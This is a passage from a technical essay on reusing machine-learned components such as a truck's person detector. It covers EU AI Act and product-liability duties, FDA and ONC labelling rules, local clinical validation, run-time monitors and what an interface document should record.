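There appears to be no study that links better documentation to fewer failures of reused models. Because serious failures are rare, a study of failures in the field would need many integrators. Testing an earlier step would be much easier. Researchers could give two groups of engineers the same detector and the same plans for the yard, with a typical card for one group and explicit limits on light and camera height for the other, then count how many in each group object to the plans. For now, the argument for stating limits relies on cases such as Ariane 5 and Patriot, where somebody had the relevant information but the people who needed it did not.

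### Instructions for use under the EU AI Act

Lawmakers have imposed documentation duties without such a study. The main duties in the EU AI Act apply to high-risk systems, which include systems for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and safety components of certain regulated products. Under the Act, the provider is the party that puts a system on the market under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. For a hiring tool assembled from bought-in models, the integrator is the provider and the employer using the tool is the deployer.

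The EU postponed these duties in 2026, as the National Law Review reported that July in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties for the listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use. These must cover the intended purpose, the tested and expected accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for particular groups of people, specifications for the input data, and relevant information about the training and test data. The requirement to disclose circumstances is close to a duty to state validity limits, but it covers only circumstances the provider knows or could foresee.

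Deployers have a matching duty under Article 26 to follow the instructions. If they control the input data, they must also make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose.

These articles largely do not apply to cars and aircraft, which the Act leaves to the laws for their own sectors. Before putting a detector into an industrial vehicle, a company should check which product law governs the vehicle.

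### When an integrator takes over the provider's duties

Suppose a company buys a system that ranks internal reports by relevance and uses it to rank job applications. Hiring is a high-risk use, so under Article 25 the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all of a provider's duties. The same applies to a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

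The original supplier then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must cooperate with the new provider. It has to hand over the necessary information and give the technical access and help that the new provider can reasonably expect. A supplier can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. A customer who does so anyway has no right under this article to the supplier's help.

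The Act's trigger is a change of purpose or a substantial modification, but many of the failures described so far came from a change of conditions. An employer might take a tool that ranks applicants for office jobs and use it for warehouse jobs. The purpose is still to rank applicants, though the applicants and the correct rankings may be quite different. However, the Act defines intended purpose to include "the specific context and conditions of use" that the provider specifies. If the provider limited the tool to office jobs, using it for warehouse jobs could count as a new purpose. If the provider set no such limit, that would be much harder to argue. Precise limits may therefore help determine who is responsible, as well as warn the user. Regulators and courts have not yet settled how far this reasoning applies.

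A supplier whose component goes into somebody else's high-risk system has a separate duty to make a written agreement with the provider, specifying the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Act doesn't list any other required contents, so an integrator who doesn't know what to ask for may get very little. Suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. An integrator who downloads an open detector therefore has nobody to make an agreement with, but still has all the provider's duties.

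### Information about general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models have had documentation duties since 2 August 2025, and those whose models were already on the market have until 2 August 2027. Under Article 53 they must give companies that intend to build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties. Annex XII lists the minimum contents. The list has more in common with an ordinary interface document than Article 13 does:

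| | Article 13, high-risk systems | Annex XII, general-purpose models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use | Intended purpose | Intended tasks, suitable types of system, acceptable-use policy |
| Test results | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Not listed |
| Conditions that affect performance | Known and foreseeable ones | Not listed |
| Data | Input specifications and information on datasets, where appropriate | Type, origin and curation of the data, where applicable |
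| Technical fit | Computing resources and maintenance | Input and output formats, software versions, tools needed for integration |

A developer could address every item in the annex without publishing a single test result or describing the test harness. The general duty to explain capabilities and limitations should cover this information, but it lets the developer decide how to provide it. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 54.8% in another at the same effort setting, so publishing only the higher score would mislead a customer whose harness resembles the second.

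Developers who release a model and its details under a free and open-source licence don't have to provide this documentation, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk under the Act. An integrator who fine-tunes a model can take on some of the developer's duties. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest a threshold of more than a third of the computing power used for the original training, which few integrators will approach.

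### Liability for a defective component in the EU

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 sets out who must compensate people injured by a defective product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 directive. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered harm and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was negligent. The directive expressly counts software as a product, and software can also be a component.

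Suppose the freight-yard truck hits a worker in an unlit corner of the yard. The worker can claim against the truck's maker. If a defect in the detector made the truck defective, the worker can also claim against the detector's supplier, and each company is liable for the full amount. A contract between the two companies may settle how they share the cost, but it can't reduce what they owe the worker.

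The supplier's best defence would probably be that the fault lay in the truck. A component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product or to instructions from that product's maker. A supplier whose documentation limited the detector to lit areas and camera heights up to 1.5 m could cite those limits and the truck's camera height of 2.5 m. A supplier who had stated neither limit would be in a weaker position, because courts judge a product partly by its instructions and by the uses its maker could reasonably foresee.

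Another defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict this defence. It seems unlikely to succeed for ordinary distribution shift, which researchers have measured many times. Makers can also normally argue that a defect arose after they supplied the product. That argument fails if the cause was a software update under their control, or the lack of an update needed for safety.

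Records also matter in court. A judge can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply. Courts can also presume a defect, or its connection to the harm, if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A supplier with poor test records therefore faces a greater risk of liability than one that can show what it tested and the limits of those tests.

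The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a truck maker builds such a detector into its product, the injured worker can claim against the truck maker but not against the volunteers who wrote the detector. These rules are too new for any court to have applied them to a reused learned component, so we can judge how well the defences work only from the text.

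### FDA labelling

The FDA's general rules require a prescription device's labelling to include indications, relevant hazards and precautions. Some kinds of AI device are subject to more specific rules, which are among the closest existing legal equivalents to an interface document for a learned component. One, 21 CFR 892.2080, covers software that moves urgent scans to the front of a radiologist's queue. The software's maker must describe the patients for whom the device is indicated, the compatible imaging hardware and protocols, and the situations in which the device may fail or perform below expectations. The maker must also summarise the tests, with results broken down by factors such as disease stage and imaging equipment.

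In January 2025 the FDA published *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, draft guidance for AI devices in general. Like other FDA guidance, it doesn't bind manufacturers. It recommends that labelling explain the model's inputs and outputs, performance and known limitations, and it includes an example model card.

A manufacturer that makes a major change to the intended use of an FDA-cleared device generally has to apply again. As under the EU Act, installing the device for the same use at a hospital with very different patients would not normally require a new application. The hospital has to compare the labelling with its own patients and scanners.

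### The American rule on source attributes

Many prediction tools inside electronic health records never go through FDA review as devices. The US government briefly had another rule for these tools, known as HTI-1. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies record systems, and hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare payment programme. From January 2025, HTI-1 required certified systems that supplied a predictive tool to show users 31 "source attributes". HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) says these included intended use, out-of-scope use and descriptions of training and test data. Others covered the tool's funding, known risks, validation, performance and maintenance. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

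Some groups were already publishing such labels. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI) had designed one called Model Facts, first for its own sepsis model. DIHI's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* describes how the institute updated the label to meet the new rule.

ONC has now withdrawn the requirement through a later rule, HTI-5, which appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December. According to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), the rule removes all the source-attribute requirements and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. Developers may still publish the information but no longer need to do so for certification.

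National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* traces ONC's reasoning for the withdrawal to reports from developers that most clinical users did not engage with the information. ONC also argued that compliance discouraged investment and that AI safety belonged under other rules, according to Nonalgorithmic's 2026 essay *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*

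Developers' reports that bedside clinicians don't open model cards are plausible, but the developers also bore the cost of the requirement, and clinicians were not the only intended readers. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, and that some pointed out that the people who needed the attributes worked in hospitals' purchasing, governance and safety teams. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements as they were. How often clinicians open a card doesn't show whether a purchasing team would reject an unsuitable tool because of it, and there has been little time to find out, since the rule will have been in force for only two years.

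Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that hospital and clinician groups also objected that they would now have to vet AI themselves. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule, but it is unclear whether that rule would include new disclosure requirements. Until then, a hospital that wants the 31 attributes has to ask for them in its purchase contract, and again for every model update. A group with hundreds of hospitals can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power, even though its patients may differ most from those in the developer's data.

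## Evidence on local testing and run-time monitoring

A hospital that can't get this information from a supplier can still test the model on its own patients. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (Lee, In and colleagues, 2026) recommends doing this in stages. The hospital first runs the model on stored records with known outcomes. It then runs the model silently, recording its outputs on live data without anyone acting on them. Finally, the hospital puts the model into clinical use and studies its effect on patients.

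Each stage can reveal problems that the previous one misses. For example, stored records may list a laboratory result under the time the blood was drawn, even though the ward received it two hours later. A retrospective test would then give the model information it won't have in practice. Running the model silently reveals this delay, but not how nurses respond to alerts. There is little evidence on the last stage. None of the 59 publications that Lee and colleagues reviewed had prospectively measured how a deployed model affected decisions or outcomes.

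The freight-yard truck's integrator could follow the same order. It would run the person detector on recordings from a camera at 2.5 m, then run it silently while a human drives, and then let one truck use it at low speed in the lit lanes with a driver aboard. During silent operation, reviewers need to check the images in which the detector reported someone and also watch a random sample of the recordings to find people it missed.

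### The case for testing at every site

The last test before a medical model goes into use is often external validation, which uses data from a different population than the one the developers used. *All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) argues that recurring local validation should replace it. Researchers tend to choose external datasets because they are available, and a good result is evidence only about those patients, at that facility, in that period. Many models also rely on "operational inputs", which describe how a hospital delivers care rather than the patient's biology. If a readmission model worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, Youssef and colleagues would ask how, given how different the patients and routines are.

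The proposal is to test the model at each site before use and repeat the test regularly, as companies that run many learned models already do. The hospital would first test the model on historical data, then run it silently, and then fine-tune it on the data it had collected. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023), the version published in *Nature Medicine*, adds that staff may act differently on the same recommendation from one hospital to the next, and that only local tests can take this into account. The data used for fine-tuning can't also be used to test the tuned model, so the hospital needs a second silent period after the change.

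Other researchers accept the premises but disagree that external validation should be replaced. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) also points out that patients and measurement procedures vary between places and change over time. It concludes that promising models need more validation studies to find out how much performance varies. *From bedside to bench* treats external validation as essential for any tool meant for use beyond its original setting. It also warns of difficulties in validating a tool after deployment, such as alerts changing the outcomes that researchers use to score the model.

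External tests seem worth keeping because a hospital choosing among twenty models can't run each of them silently for three months. Results from several other sites can help it discard the poor models and give it an idea of the range of performance to expect. A local test then shows where in that range a model falls at that hospital. Buyers often lack even the results from other sites. Only 9 of the 59 publications in Lee and colleagues' review reported a test at another institution.

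### Sites with few patients or few staff

Youssef and colleagues would want a pilot phase even at a site that has no suitable data and relies on a test at a similar hospital. They argue that nobody has a validated measure of how similar two populations are, and that hospitals with similar patients can have very different equipment and routines. They also think small amounts of local data can help, and cite a model of patient deterioration that researchers adapted to COVID-19 with data from the first few weeks of the pandemic.

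This reply may be too optimistic for the smallest sites. Brown, Malin and Davis (2026), in *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, studied a readmission model at an urban teaching hospital and two satellite hospitals in mostly rural parts of Tennessee. They used published guidelines to calculate how many cases each hospital needed to recalibrate the model, meaning to adjust its predicted risks to match local readmission rates.

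| Hospital | Cases required | Cases available |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Urban | 14,224 | 42,303 |
| Satellite 1 | 16,461 | 3,187 |
| Satellite 2 | 15,299 | 905 |

Recalibrating with the available local data brought the predictions at the satellites closer to the ideal but made the results more variable. Pooling the three hospitals' data gave much the same result as using the urban hospital's alone, because that hospital supplied 88% to 97% of the cases. Brown and colleagues also tried resampling the local cases until there were enough. This worked at the first satellite but not at the second, probably because the calibration overfitted to a few repeated cases.

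Testing a model without adjusting it can require a different number of cases than adjusting it does, but rare events make both difficult. Suppose 18 of 905 patients (2%) have the complication a model should predict, and the model identifies 15 of them. Its detection rate is 83%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 59% to 96%. A hospital could not tell from this result whether the model was excellent or mediocre.

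In 2024, 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI, according to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, a government survey report from ASTP. Healthcare Dive reports from the same survey that 82% of the hospitals using it had evaluated its accuracy and 79% had evaluated or monitored it after installation. Larger, urban and system-affiliated hospitals were more likely to report local evaluation, according to *Predictive AI adoption climbs as hospitals tighten governance*. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* lists a lack of technical infrastructure, dedicated staff and funding among the common obstacles in rural health.

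Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reported that 61% of hospitals using such models in 2023 had checked their accuracy on their own data. The 82% for the following year is much higher, but the two surveys may not have measured the same thing. A hospital that reported an evaluation could have done anything from glancing at 50 records to running a full silent trial.

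A small hospital could ask a larger partner to do the analysis, as long as someone reports the small hospital's results separately. Even with little data, its staff can also check within days whether every input reaches the model, whether the units match and how many alerts a ward would receive. These checks can catch a sepsis model that is connected incorrectly, but they don't measure its accuracy.

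### How many night tests the truck needs

The truck's integrator can stage encounters with people or dummies and choose the conditions, whereas a hospital has to wait for patients. If the integrator lowers the camera to the old height, so that the supplier's tests still count, another 1,140 night tests without a failure would be enough for a limit of 0.001.

If it continued the supplier's test programme, with 2% of tests at night, it would have to run 57,000 tests to get those 1,140 night tests. The other 55,860 would take place by day and would not lower the bound. At five minutes per test, the night tests alone would take 95 hours, while all 57,000 would take 4,750 hours.

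If camera height may affect detection, none of the old tests count for a camera at 2.5 m, and the integrator needs 3,000 new clean tests in the same mix of conditions as the yard. The integrator should also treat lit and unlit night work separately, because the supplier ran only three of its 3,000 tests in unlit places. The last column shows how many tests in the supplier's old mix would be needed to produce the required number.

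| Condition | Share of yard use | Clean tests needed | Total tests in the old mix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day | 60% | 1,800 | about 1,840 |
| Night, lit | 20% | 600 | about 31,600 |
| Night, unlit | 20% | 600 | 600,000 |

The limit of 0.001 is an average over all the yard's work. If every failure happened at night, the detector could miss one person in 400 at night and still meet the limit. An integrator needs 3,000 night tests without a failure to show that the detector meets the same limit at night alone.

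One miss in 3,000 tests raises the bound from 0.001 to about 0.0016. To return to 0.001, the integrator needs about 4,740 tests in total with no further misses, with conditions in the same proportions as in the yard, so about 1,900 of them at night. It should decide before testing whether to allow this extension, because allowing it lowers the confidence in the result from 95% to about 92%. If the integrator retrains the detector to correct the miss, it has to start the count again.

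### What a run-time monitor can check

A local test covers only the conditions on the days it was run. A run-time monitor works during operation, usually without access to the correct answers. The simplest kind compares measurable conditions, such as light, speed or altitude, with stated limits. Another kind looks for unfamiliar inputs by comparing each image with the training data. A third kind tries to predict the component's errors by learning which inputs that component handles badly.

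### Detecting people from an air taxi

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) tried the first two kinds in flight. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) used a six-rotor drone to stand in for an air taxi that must not land if anyone is on the landing site. A neural network searched images from a downward-facing camera for people, represented by mannequins. The researchers set the detector's limits at an altitude of 20 to 50 m, a speed of up to 10 m/s and a camera angle within 10 degrees of vertical.

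They made twelve flights, deliberately breaking at least one of these limits on six of them, and recorded 6,993 images. They labelled 587 randomly selected images by hand. Across the labelled images, the detector found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. In the labelled images taken within the limits, it found 87% of the mannequins, and 96% of its detections were correct.

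The limits were evidently relevant to this detector, but the share of people found rose only because the calculation left out the images on which the detector did worst. The monitor did not help the detector find more people, so the aircraft has to treat an image outside the limits as "unknown" and not as an empty landing site. The size of the improvement also depends on the flight plan. One flight was at 80 m and two had the camera tilted by 45 degrees, so an operator who seldom goes that far outside the limits would see a smaller improvement.

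Even within the limits, the detector missed 13% of the mannequins. Torens and colleagues suggest that the aircraft could hover and take several images. The chance of missing the same person in three images would be about 0.2% if the misses were independent, but successive images are seldom independent, so the real figure could be much higher.

For the last flight, the researchers stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a fault that blurs the image. The aircraft flew at 40 m and 5 m/s with the camera vertical, so the checks on altitude, speed and angle detected no problem. The researchers compared four properties of the images: brightness, saturation, entropy (a stand-in for contrast) and the proportion of edges. The first three looked similar with and without the tape, but the proportion of edges was at most 0.01 in the taped images and at least 0.1 in the others.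 A threshold between these values would have separated the images perfectly, but the researchers found the gap after the flights and had tried only one strength of blur.

An image can also be unusual only in its combination of properties. Torens and colleagues therefore use the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how properties vary together:

distance² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x contains the image's properties, μ their averages in the training data and Σ their covariances. Suppose brightness and edges have a correlation of 0.9. An image one standard deviation above average in both has a distance of about 1. An image one standard deviation above average in brightness and one below in edges has a distance of about 4.5, though neither value is unusual on its own. The designer has to choose a cut-off distance, and a lower one makes the detector unavailable more often.

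### Predicting errors from degraded images

Researchers at the University of York and at Oxford built a monitor of the third kind (Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024, *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*). They started with a network that read German speed-limit signs with 98% accuracy. They then added haze and blur to 4,110 test images, with each effect at five levels including none, which gave 25 combinations and 102,750 images.

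They ran the sign reader on each combination and assigned a response according to its accuracy:

| Sign reader's accuracy | Combinations | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% or more | 15 | Normal driving |
| 40% to 70% | 7 | Limited top speed |
| Below 40% | 3 | Hand over to a person or stop |

They then trained a second network, the monitor, to choose the right response for each image. It was correct for 92% of the test images. Always answering "normal driving" would have been correct for 60%, since 15 of the 25 equally large groups have that label, so the monitor had learned something useful.

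The result on a real road would probably be lower than 92%. Vardal and colleagues shuffled the degraded images before dividing them into training and test sets, so versions of the same photograph very likely ended up in both. The test also used the same artificial haze and blur as the training. They describe the work as an initial demonstration and intend to try more realistic degradation.

The labels also limit what the monitor can do. Each image is labelled with the average result for its level of haze and blur rather than its own result. The monitor can therefore be correct in answering "normal driving" even when the reader gets the sign wrong. At the bottom of the "normal driving" band, this would happen for three signs in ten. A real car would need much stricter thresholds.

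### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

The main criticism of monitors for unfamiliar inputs is that an unfamiliar input is not the same as a wrong output. Guérin and colleagues made this criticism in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2023), which Vardal and colleagues cite for the finding that a good detector of unfamiliar inputs isn't necessarily an effective safety monitor.

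Both experiments support the distinction. The DLR detector missed 13% of the mannequins under conditions its designers had planned for. The York sign reader still reached at least 70% accuracy on 14 of the 24 combinations that contained some haze or blur, so an alarm for every degraded image would often have been unnecessary.

As an invented example, suppose the truck encounters 10,000 people, 1,000 of whom wear a new kind of work clothing. The detector misses 20 of those 1,000 and 80 of the other 9,000. A monitor that recognised the new clothing perfectly would raise 1,000 alarms but catch only 20 of the 100 misses. The other 80 misses would go unnoticed, and 980 of the alarms would be for people the detector had found.

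An integrator should therefore ask what share of the component's errors a monitor catches, and how many false alarms it raises for each error it catches. Accuracy at spotting unfamiliar inputs doesn't measure either. Unfamiliar inputs are still worth recording, because a week with many of them is a good reason to repeat the local tests.

### The monitor's own validity limits

A monitor is also a component qualified under particular conditions. DLR's altitude check subtracts the ground elevation on a stored map from the satellite-positioning altitude, so it needs a correct map of the new flying area. A brightness check that averages the whole image may pass a night scene in the yard because a floodlight fills one corner, even though the person is standing in the dark.

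A monitor that predicts errors is tied even more closely to its original use. Vardal and colleagues labelled their training images by how well one sign reader performed on them. If the supplier updates the reader, the same haze may affect it differently, so the labels need checking and the monitor may need retraining.

Qualifying a monitor can also take more data than qualifying the component. By the 3/n rule, showing that the monitor overlooks at most 1% of the detector's misses requires about 300 misses, all caught by the monitor. If the detector misses one person in 1,000, the integrator would need about 300,000 encounters to collect 300 misses. The integrator can produce misses faster by degrading images, as the York researchers did, but the claim then applies to misses caused by artificial degradation.

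The monitor and the component can also fail together. If both run on one computer, a crash can stop them at the same time. The flight tests by Torens and colleagues did not cover running the two on independent hardware.

### What happens after an alarm

An alarm reduces risk only if the system can respond safely. Torens and colleagues propose that the air taxi could wait in a hover, use another landing site or pass the decision to a pilot. Hovering can only be temporary because the battery runs down. Their prototype was not connected to the autopilot. In their design, a warning light comes on, a counter shows how many images from the last 30 seconds fell outside the limits, and the pilot looks at the picture and decides. This works only if the pilot has enough time and a clear enough image.

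The truck can usually slow down or stop. If fog limits its detector's reliable range to 6 m, slowing from 25 to 15 km/h reduces the stopping distance from 10.1 m to 4.1 m, so the truck can keep working. Stopping can be unsafe, for instance on a level crossing or in front of a fire exit, so the integrator has to plan where the truck may stop.

Vardal and colleagues suggest that a monitor might wait for several high-risk inputs before it gives a warning, to reduce false alarms. At ten images per second, waiting for five bad images takes about half a second. At 25 km/h, the truck travels another 3.5 m in that time, which leaves it less distance to stop. The integrator could slow the truck gently after the first bad image and brake fully only if the problem continues.

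False alarms can also reduce safety. Vardal and colleagues warn that operators may ignore or switch off a monitor that raises too many. In the air taxi, repeated false detections could exhaust the alternative landing sites, and Torens and colleagues note that an attacker could trigger such detections.

Frequent alarms are a problem even when they are correct. If the truck stops whenever it enters an unlit part of the yard, it can't do 20% of its work. Torens and colleagues see three options for a system that often leaves its limits: a more capable component, a fallback that does the job nearly as well, or a narrower permitted use. For the truck, these could be a detector qualified for the dark, a human driver for the unlit lanes, or a route that avoids those lanes.

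The designer also has to decide when the component may resume. With a single light threshold of 20 lux, a truck driving between lamps could switch in and out of fallback every few seconds. Requiring 30 lux before the component resumes would prevent much of this, but the truck would spend some extra time in fallback. Torens and colleagues also recommend warnings before the limit and a gradual loss of function, so that a person doesn't have to take over without notice.

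## What the interface document should record

Engineers considering reusing a component usually check that its interfaces fit the new system, that it can withstand the new environment, and that it provides the required function and performance. According to Shadab and Salado, engineers can often check these things by reading the component's interface document. In their 2020 paper, Shadab and Salado ask what such a document would have to contain for an AI-enabled component.

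### A first template

Their answer combines three existing kinds of document. Hardware descriptions contribute the signal, the medium that carries it and the coding that represents it. Software descriptions contribute the component's visible properties, operations, events, constraints, configuration, and qualities such as security and reliability. The model card becomes a single field. Shadab and Salado then add fields for behaviour that ordinary interface documents leave out, and five of these are especially relevant to the freight-yard truck's person detector:

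| Added field | What it describes | For the person detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity level | How reliable the component is when the system changes | How many more people it misses as the light fades |
| Noise handling | How the interface filters noise from the environment | Whether it removes grain from night images |
| Interactions | How other parts of the system filter or transform what reaches the component | Lens, brightness correction, image compression |
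| Type of change | What may change, how, and how uncertain this is | New camera, software update, new work clothing |
| Verification strategy | How developers verified the component | Recorded images, staged encounters or simulation |

Most of the other additions concern components that adapt or cooperate during operation. For example, suppliers would describe how a component balances gathering new information against using what it has already learned, and whether it might unintentionally compete with other components. These additions would mostly not apply to a detector with fixed weights.

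Shadab and Salado called the template ongoing work. It has no units or measurable limits, so one supplier could enter "low" for sensitivity while another gave miss rates at ten light levels. The paper doesn't fill in the template for a real component or test whether it helps engineers make better decisions.

*Datasheets for Machine Learning Sensors* (Stewart, Warden and colleagues, 2023) goes further for a narrower product, a sensor that contains both a camera and a model and outputs only a result, such as whether a person is in view. The datasheet covers hardware specifications, the model, the dataset, and tests of the whole device under varying conditions. The paper includes completed datasheets for two person sensors, one open-source and one commercial. Integrators who never receive the raw image can't change its preprocessing, a common way for reuse to go wrong, but they still decide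 how high to mount the sensor.

### Eleven fields

A fuller record needs entries that an integrator can compare with a real system. The failures in earlier sections suggest these:

| Field | What the supplier writes | Failure it guards against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version and configuration | Exact release, numerical precision, settings and data files | Relying on test results for a different model |
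| Function and correct output | The task and the rule for scoring an output | A detector that ignores people in vehicles because its annotators did |
| Sensors and preprocessing | Sensor model, mounting, frame rate and every step between sensor and model | A large loss of accuracy with another car's cameras |
| Operating conditions | Limits in units such as lux, metres and km/h | A warning against "very long run times" that gives no number of hours |
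| Test counts and results | Successes and failures for each combination of conditions | A good average that hides poor results in fog |
| Gaps and known failures | Combinations with few or no tests, or with poor results | A limit that the developers know about and outside reviewers don't, as with Ariane 5 |
| Base rate and threshold | How common positive cases were in the tests, and error rates at several thresholds | Mostly false alarms where positive cases are rare |
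| Host system and users | Delays, independent safeguards, and who can intervene | Reusing software without the interlocks that had made it safe |
| Behaviour outside the limits | What the component sends, and how quickly | An empty list of detections that looks like a clear path |
| Required monitors | What to check, the cut-off, and the share of errors caught | A blurred lens that checks on speed and altitude don't detect |
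| Events that end validity | Changes after which someone must test again | An old feature that misbehaves after an update elsewhere |

The version field has to cover data as well as code. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a flawed configuration file that caused outages on 8.5 million Windows systems. According to Shaw's summary, the company first explained that it had validated its code in February and had released only data that night. A detector's weights and alarm threshold are also data. The supplier can identify each file by a hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents that changes if the contents do.

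To define a correct output, the interface document needs more than a list of object types. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, want interfaces to specify the coordinate system, units, uncertainty, source of the information and how long it remains valid. This last item matters because the truck keeps moving. If the truck is travelling at 25 km/h and a person's position relative to it is 0.3 seconds out of date, the person may be 2.1 m closer than reported.

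Unit errors can make a bad input look normal. In an example from Kaakai and colleagues, a scaling error turns an altitude of 20,000 feet into 2,000 feet. The component's limit is 15,000 feet, so a range check would reject the true value but accept the wrong one. They suggest comparing the value with an independent source.

Conditions missing from the document are harder to deal with. Kaakai and colleagues describe a take-off model whose listed operating conditions include altitude and airspeed but omit air temperature. In warmer air, the model receives an airspeed that looks normal but is wrong for the situation, and it responds as if the aircraft were in a different state. They warn that monitors may not detect such cases. A partial remedy is to record everything that stayed the same throughout the tests. For example, the detector's supplier can record that every test used a camera height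 of 1 m, even if it doesn't know whether height matters.

Kaakai and colleagues distinguish between a model and the component that contains it when describing behaviour outside the limits. Their take-off model must not receive data from below sea level, but the component must still handle such data, for instance by switching to another function. Similarly, the software around the person detector could withhold images that are too dark and send "unavailable". Zheng and colleagues also want components to report an unknown or degraded status when an assumption fails.

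Bug fixes should be among the events that end validity. Shaw describes software for measuring semiconductor wafers. Other teams had come to depend on some of its data that was meant only for internal use, and they complained when it changed. Fixing a bug could also cause trouble if users had already compensated for it. Suppose the detector places people 0.2 m too close, and the truck's software adds 0.2 m to correct this. After the supplier fixes the detector, the truck will place everyone 0.2 m too far away.

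### Why separate ranges mislead

Suppose the supplier's 3,000 tests, all without a miss, had this mix of light and weather:

| | Dry | Rain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Day | 2,640 | 300 |
| Night, lit | 57 | 0 |
| Night, unlit | 3 | 0 |

The supplier could truthfully write "light: day and night" and "weather: dry and rain", although it ran no tests on a rainy night. If it rains during a quarter of the yard's night work, 10% of the truck's use will be in this untested combination.

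Giving a separate range for each of two variables describes a rectangle, but the conditions a system can handle, or will ever meet, often form another shape. Kaakai and colleagues' full flight envelope, the permitted combinations of altitude and airspeed, is an irregular hexagon. Their take-off ranges also include an aircraft standing still at 15,000 feet, which can't happen because no airport has a runway that high. A supplier doesn't need to test impossible combinations, but it should mark them as impossible so that nobody mistakes them for gaps in the testing.

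Rain at night seems to be particularly hard for detectors. A benchmark for detectors trained only on sunny daytime images includes fog, clear nights, rain at dusk and rain at night. *RT-SDGOD* (2026) describes the fog and clear-night images as relatively mild changes and both kinds of rain as more severe. *GIFT* (2026) reports scores of 65.9 mAP in rain at dusk and 49.9 in rain at night for its method. However, according to *Multi-Modal Guided Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (2026), the rainy night images are synthetic versions of clear night images, and the dusk images are renderings. The benchmark also has no rainy daytime images, so it can't show how much harder rain and darkness are together than separately.

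An integrator can measure how many combinations are missing. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, compare datasets by the combinations of conditions they contain. The measure for moving a model to new data is:

share missing = combinations in the new use but absent from the old data ÷ all combinations in the new use

According to *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022), 0 means the old data contains every new combination and 1 means it contains none.

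If the integrator lowers the truck's camera to 1 m, the yard has three kinds of light, two kinds of weather and one camera height. The supplier's tests include all six values, so checking each value separately finds nothing missing. Pairing values from different conditions gives 11 combinations, and the tests lack two of them, or 18% (lit night with rain and unlit night with rain). With the camera at 2.5 m, the tests lack seven of the 11 pairs, or 64%.

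This approach may explain a puzzling result in slides from a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission workshop. Researchers had 21,151 aerial images from Southern California and 10,849 from Northern California, and trained a model on each set to decide whether an image contained an aeroplane. The southern model did worse on northern images, but the northern model did no worse on southern images, despite its smaller training set. The researchers divided each of 12 image features into three ranges, which gives 594 possible pairs of ranges from different features. The northern images contained nearly all the pairs found in the southern images, whereas the southern images lacked more of the pairs found in the northern ones. These missing pairs are a plausible explanation for the result, but a single comparison between two regions is weak evidence for it.

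Testing every pair of condition levels takes far less work than testing every combination. Five conditions with three levels each produce 243 combinations but only 90 pairs, and about a dozen well-chosen scenarios can include every pair. The usual reason for testing only small combinations, given in *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023), is that interactions between a few parameters cause most software failures. *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* uses the same idea to build image test sets and find where data is missing.

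This reasoning is weaker for learned components. One run of a conventional program often shows whether a combination triggers a bug, but a detector might find nine people out of ten in the same conditions. The measure also counts a pair as present after a single test, so three clean tests on unlit nights count as much as 2,640 on dry days. The record should therefore give the number of tests for each combination. Some failures may also need three conditions at once, such as night, a high camera and dark clothing.

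### Comparing the detector's record with the truck

With a record like this, the integrator can reach one of three decisions on each line:

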